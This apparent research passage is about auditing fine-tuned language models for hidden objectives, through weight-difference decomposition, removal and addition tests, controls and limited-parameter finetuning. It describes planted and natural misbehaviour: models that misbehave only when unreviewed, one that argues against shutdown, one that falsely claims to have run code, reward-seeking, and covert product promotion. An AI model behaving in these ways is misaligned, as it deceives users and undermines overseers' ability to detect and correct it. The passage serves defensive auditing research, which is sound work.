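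*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the synthetic documents may not have changed what the model believed.

If maths training and code training both strengthen reward-seeking, removing the contribution of only one may leave the behaviour in place. A split could put reward-seeking in its own component, which might be the most useful one to find, but it would not match any objective on the developer's list.

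### Removing a component

Suppose an investigator has divided Δ into a maths component, a shopping component and a residual:

Δ = P_maths + P_shopping + R

The investigator suspects that the shopping component makes the model recommend the developer's products. If so, subtracting that component from the fine-tuned model should stop the recommendations and change nothing else.

The following numbers are invented. The fine-tuned model solves 80% of maths problems and recommends the products in 30% of shopping answers. The base model solves 50% of the problems and recommends the products in 2% of answers.

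| Component removed | Maths problems solved | Shopping answers recommending the products |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 52% | 29% |
| Shopping | 71% | 4% |

Removing the maths component eliminates nearly all the improvement in maths without affecting the recommendations, as it should. Removing the shopping component stops most recommendations but also lowers the maths score by 9 points. The shopping component may contain some of the maths training, or both skills may depend on something they share, such as answer format.

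A smaller update might also do worse at maths regardless of which component was removed. To check, the investigator can scale all of Δ down to the length of what remains after the removal. If the scaled-down update gives 72% in maths and 25% in recommendations, the loss in maths is mostly due to the smaller update, but the loss of recommendations is specific to the component. A random change of the same length would be too weak a comparison, because random directions usually affect a model much less than trained ones.

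Removing one component lowers the maths score by 28 points, and removing the other lowers it by 9. These falls total 37 points, but fine-tuning raised the score by only 30, so they don't measure each component's share of the improvement.

If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be inactive on the test prompts, or another component may produce the same behaviour. The test also needs enough prompts. With 100 shopping questions per model, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 30% is about 6 points, so a fall from 30% to 29% could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. An investigator who tries hundreds of components and picks the one with the largest effect should confirm that effect on new prompts, because the largest of many measured effects is partly due to chance.

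### Adding a component to the base model

Adding the shopping component to the base model tests whether the component can produce the recommendations by itself. Suppose the rate rises only from 2% to 3%, although removing the component lowered it by 26 points. The component's effect then depends almost entirely on the rest of Δ. The base model may not answer shopping questions in a way that leaves room for a recommendation. The investigator could check this by adding the component to a checkpoint with ordinary chat training, if one exists.

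A component can pass the removal test but fail the addition test, or the reverse. Suppose a model recommends a product whenever some internal sum reaches 2. If two components each contribute 1, removing either stops the recommendations, but adding either alone to the base model does not start them. If each contributes 2, adding either starts them, but removing either does not stop them. A component that fails one test may therefore still be part of the mechanism, and an investigator who tests only removal would miss both components in the second case.

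### Comparing with a model that lacks the objective

Removing or adding a component shows what it does, but not which training objective produced it. The best test of its origin is to repeat the fine-tuning without the suspected objective and split the new weight difference with the same method. If a component with the same effects appears again, it came from something else, such as the maths data, the answer format or the pre-trained model. Control models like this revealed the two false successes in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments.

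A good control keeps the shopping questions but replaces the answers with ones that recommend no particular product. Deleting the shopping examples would be a poor control because it would also shorten training and remove all the shopping questions.

The investigator also needs to know how much two runs differ by chance. Suppose the weights of the suspect model and the control are a distance of 5 apart, while two controls trained with different random seeds are 4.8 apart. If the random part is independent of the objective's effect, the objective accounts for a change of about √(5² − 4.8²), or 1.4. Most of the difference is then noise, and subtracting that difference from the suspect model would mainly replace one run's noise with another's.

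Outsiders can rarely run this test because they lack the developer's data. The developer can, and so can researchers who build test models.

### Repeating the split and checking the residual

Some splitting methods start from random values. If such a method returns different components on each run, the data do not determine the split, and the investigator should not interpret any one version. Getting the same components every time is only weak evidence that the split is right, because SVD is repeatable and still mixes overlapping objectives. Agreement between methods with different assumptions, such as a weight-based split and topics found in the output scores, is more informative.

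Repeating the fine-tuning itself with a new seed is a stricter test. Two LoRA runs on the same data can produce nearly orthogonal updates, so the investigator should compare the components' effects instead of their cosine similarity. Effects that appear with only one seed may be an accident of that run.

The residual R needs its own behavioural test, because a small residual can still contain an objective. If the named components account for 95% of Δ's squared length, the residual is 22% as long as Δ. A hidden objective that moved the weights a tenth as far as the maths training, at right angles to it, would account for about 1% of the squared length. To test R, the investigator can add it to the base model or subtract every named component from the fine-tuned model, which gives the same weights. If the resulting model still recommends the products, the split is incomplete. If it behaves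 like the base model, R may be noise or may contain an objective that the prompts didn't trigger.

If a method's components must add up exactly to Δ, there is no residual to test, so the investigator has to test the components that seem to do nothing.

### What human auditors found

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds if they plant the objective themselves. In their 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave the 52-bias model to four teams who did not know how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

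The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, among other methods, which represent a model's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. The teams also attacked the model with unusual prompts and searched its training data. Only one team had restricted access, so we can't separate the effect of access from skill or luck. The successful teams also had an advantage over somebody who has only a weight difference, because the training data included documents describing the biases. The teams had to explain the model's objective but didn't have to locate it in the weights or remove it, so their success doesn't show that anybody could have split Δ.

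### Finding a hidden behaviour by training a few weights

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a hidden behaviour by training the suspect model on open examples of it and observing how easily the model learns. Auditors then don't have to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour, as they normally would. The training updates only a random fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts needs only a small change to show it more widely. The fraction must be large enough for such a model to learn this, but too small for a model without the behaviour to learn it.

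They measure the result as

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

A model that scores 40 with 5% of the weights and 80 with all of them has a recovered elicitability of 0.5.

For their main test, Kane and colleagues built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a control trained to behave well with or without that suggestion. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, drew out the misbehaviour about equally often from the misbehaving models and the controls. After training on 450 examples with 5% of the weights, every misbehaving model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control.

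They then tried other models and other kinds of comparison.

| Model | Behaviour | Compared with | Fraction of weights that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | One planted behaviour each | Matched controls | Mostly 3–10% |
| Seven AuditBench models | One planted behaviour each | Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Apparent emotional distress | Two models without it | 15–25% |
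| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Pretending to have run code | Two unrelated behaviours in the same model | 5–10% |

The last two behaviours arose naturally, so testing on them is closer to a real audit. At 5% of the weights, Qwen3.6's recovered elicitability was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. A large search by another group had found prompts that trigger pretending to have run code, but none that trigger the other two behaviours.

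In the AuditBench test, the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. For example, the researchers probed a model with hidden scepticism about AI regulation using answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. An auditor might therefore succeed with only a rough idea of what to look for. But the researchers chose these seven models partly because the hidden behaviour was already clear compared with ordinary Qwen3-14B, which makes the test easier.

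The matched controls also had fewer training examples than the misbehaving models, about 3,600 each compared with about 7,200, so the hidden behaviour wasn't the only difference between them. The best fraction of weights to use varied too. Recovering Gemma's distress took 15–25% of the weights when the researchers compared it with other models, but only 5% when they compared it with unrelated behaviours. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several fractions and compare the whole pattern of results with controls.

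Kane and colleagues do not give rates of false alarms or missed behaviours, and they say the method isn't yet a reliable auditing tool. It needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and it does not identify what triggers that behaviour or show how Δ divides into parts.

Brief retraining could improve the removal test. Removing a component might hide a behaviour without eliminating it, much as models that have supposedly unlearned something can often regain it after a few training steps. To check, the investigator could train a small fraction of the edited model's weights on examples of the behaviour. If the edited model learned as slowly as a control, the removal was probably thorough. If it learned as quickly as the original model, part of the behaviour must remain elsewhere in the weights.

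### Why real objectives are harder

Most of these test models have one behaviour that a grader can describe in a sentence. Training a model to keep users talking, by contrast, might change its tone, how much it flatters users, the length of its answers and the number of questions it asks. Each change could be slight and have an innocent cause. A method will therefore probably do worse on real objectives than on planted ones, except perhaps where a real objective is equally narrow.

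Researchers also usually give a planted objective a large share of the training data, and Minder and colleagues found that traces in activations faded when they mixed ordinary text into that data. A weak objective can be undetectable in the weights too. Suppose the random part of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight change has independent entries and a Frobenius norm of 100. The largest singular value of that random part is about 3.1, by a standard result on random matrices. A rank-one change from a hidden objective shows up in the SVD as a separate, larger singular value only if its norm exceeds about 1.6, so SVD misses anything weaker.

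An investigator who knew the objective's direction could do much better. The random part's projection on any one direction is typically about 0.02, so a change of 0.2 would be unmistakable. But the investigator has to get the direction from reference models, and one with a different random start may give the wrong direction. Real training noise is also concentrated in fewer directions than noise with independent entries, which makes a weak objective harder to detect.

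A split can pass every test without showing what the developer intended. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic model followed wrong suggestions although nobody had rewarded agreement. A model might likewise recommend one company's products because the developer was paid to promote them, or because helpful answers in the training data happened to mention them. Retraining without the answers that mention the products would stop the recommendations in both cases. The training data, the reward code or the developer's correspondence might show which reason is correct, but Δ contains none of these.

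The model's motives are similarly uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do about equally well in training. Models with different motivations from this family could behave alike on every training task and diverge only in new situations. An investigator who tests a component on a few coding tasks and labels it "reward-seeking" has therefore chosen one of several explanations that fit the results.

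### How a partial lead helps

An audit can be useful without a complete split. The auditor can still use a component that passes only the removal test, or a list of tokens that suggests a subject, to decide where to look, and can then test that suspicion directly.

Narrowing the list of possible behaviours before testing can save a lot of GPU time. Kane and colleagues' 993 training runs on their 8-billion-parameter models took 291 hours on a single GPU, or about 18 minutes each. At that rate, testing one suspected behaviour with eight fractions and three seeds, on both the suspect model and a control, takes 48 runs and about 14 hours. Testing 500 possible behaviours would take about 7,000 hours, compared with about 140 if a component or a token list narrowed them to 10.

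A lead can be useful without being precise. Rank truncation revealed few of the 52-bias model's biases, but it led the automated investigator to suspect a connection to reward models. An auditor with the training data could search it for documents about reward models and find the rest of the biases in them. If the auditor tests a lead before accusing anybody, a mistaken one wastes some computing time. Stopping after finding one hidden objective is more dangerous, because a developer who concealed one may have concealed another.
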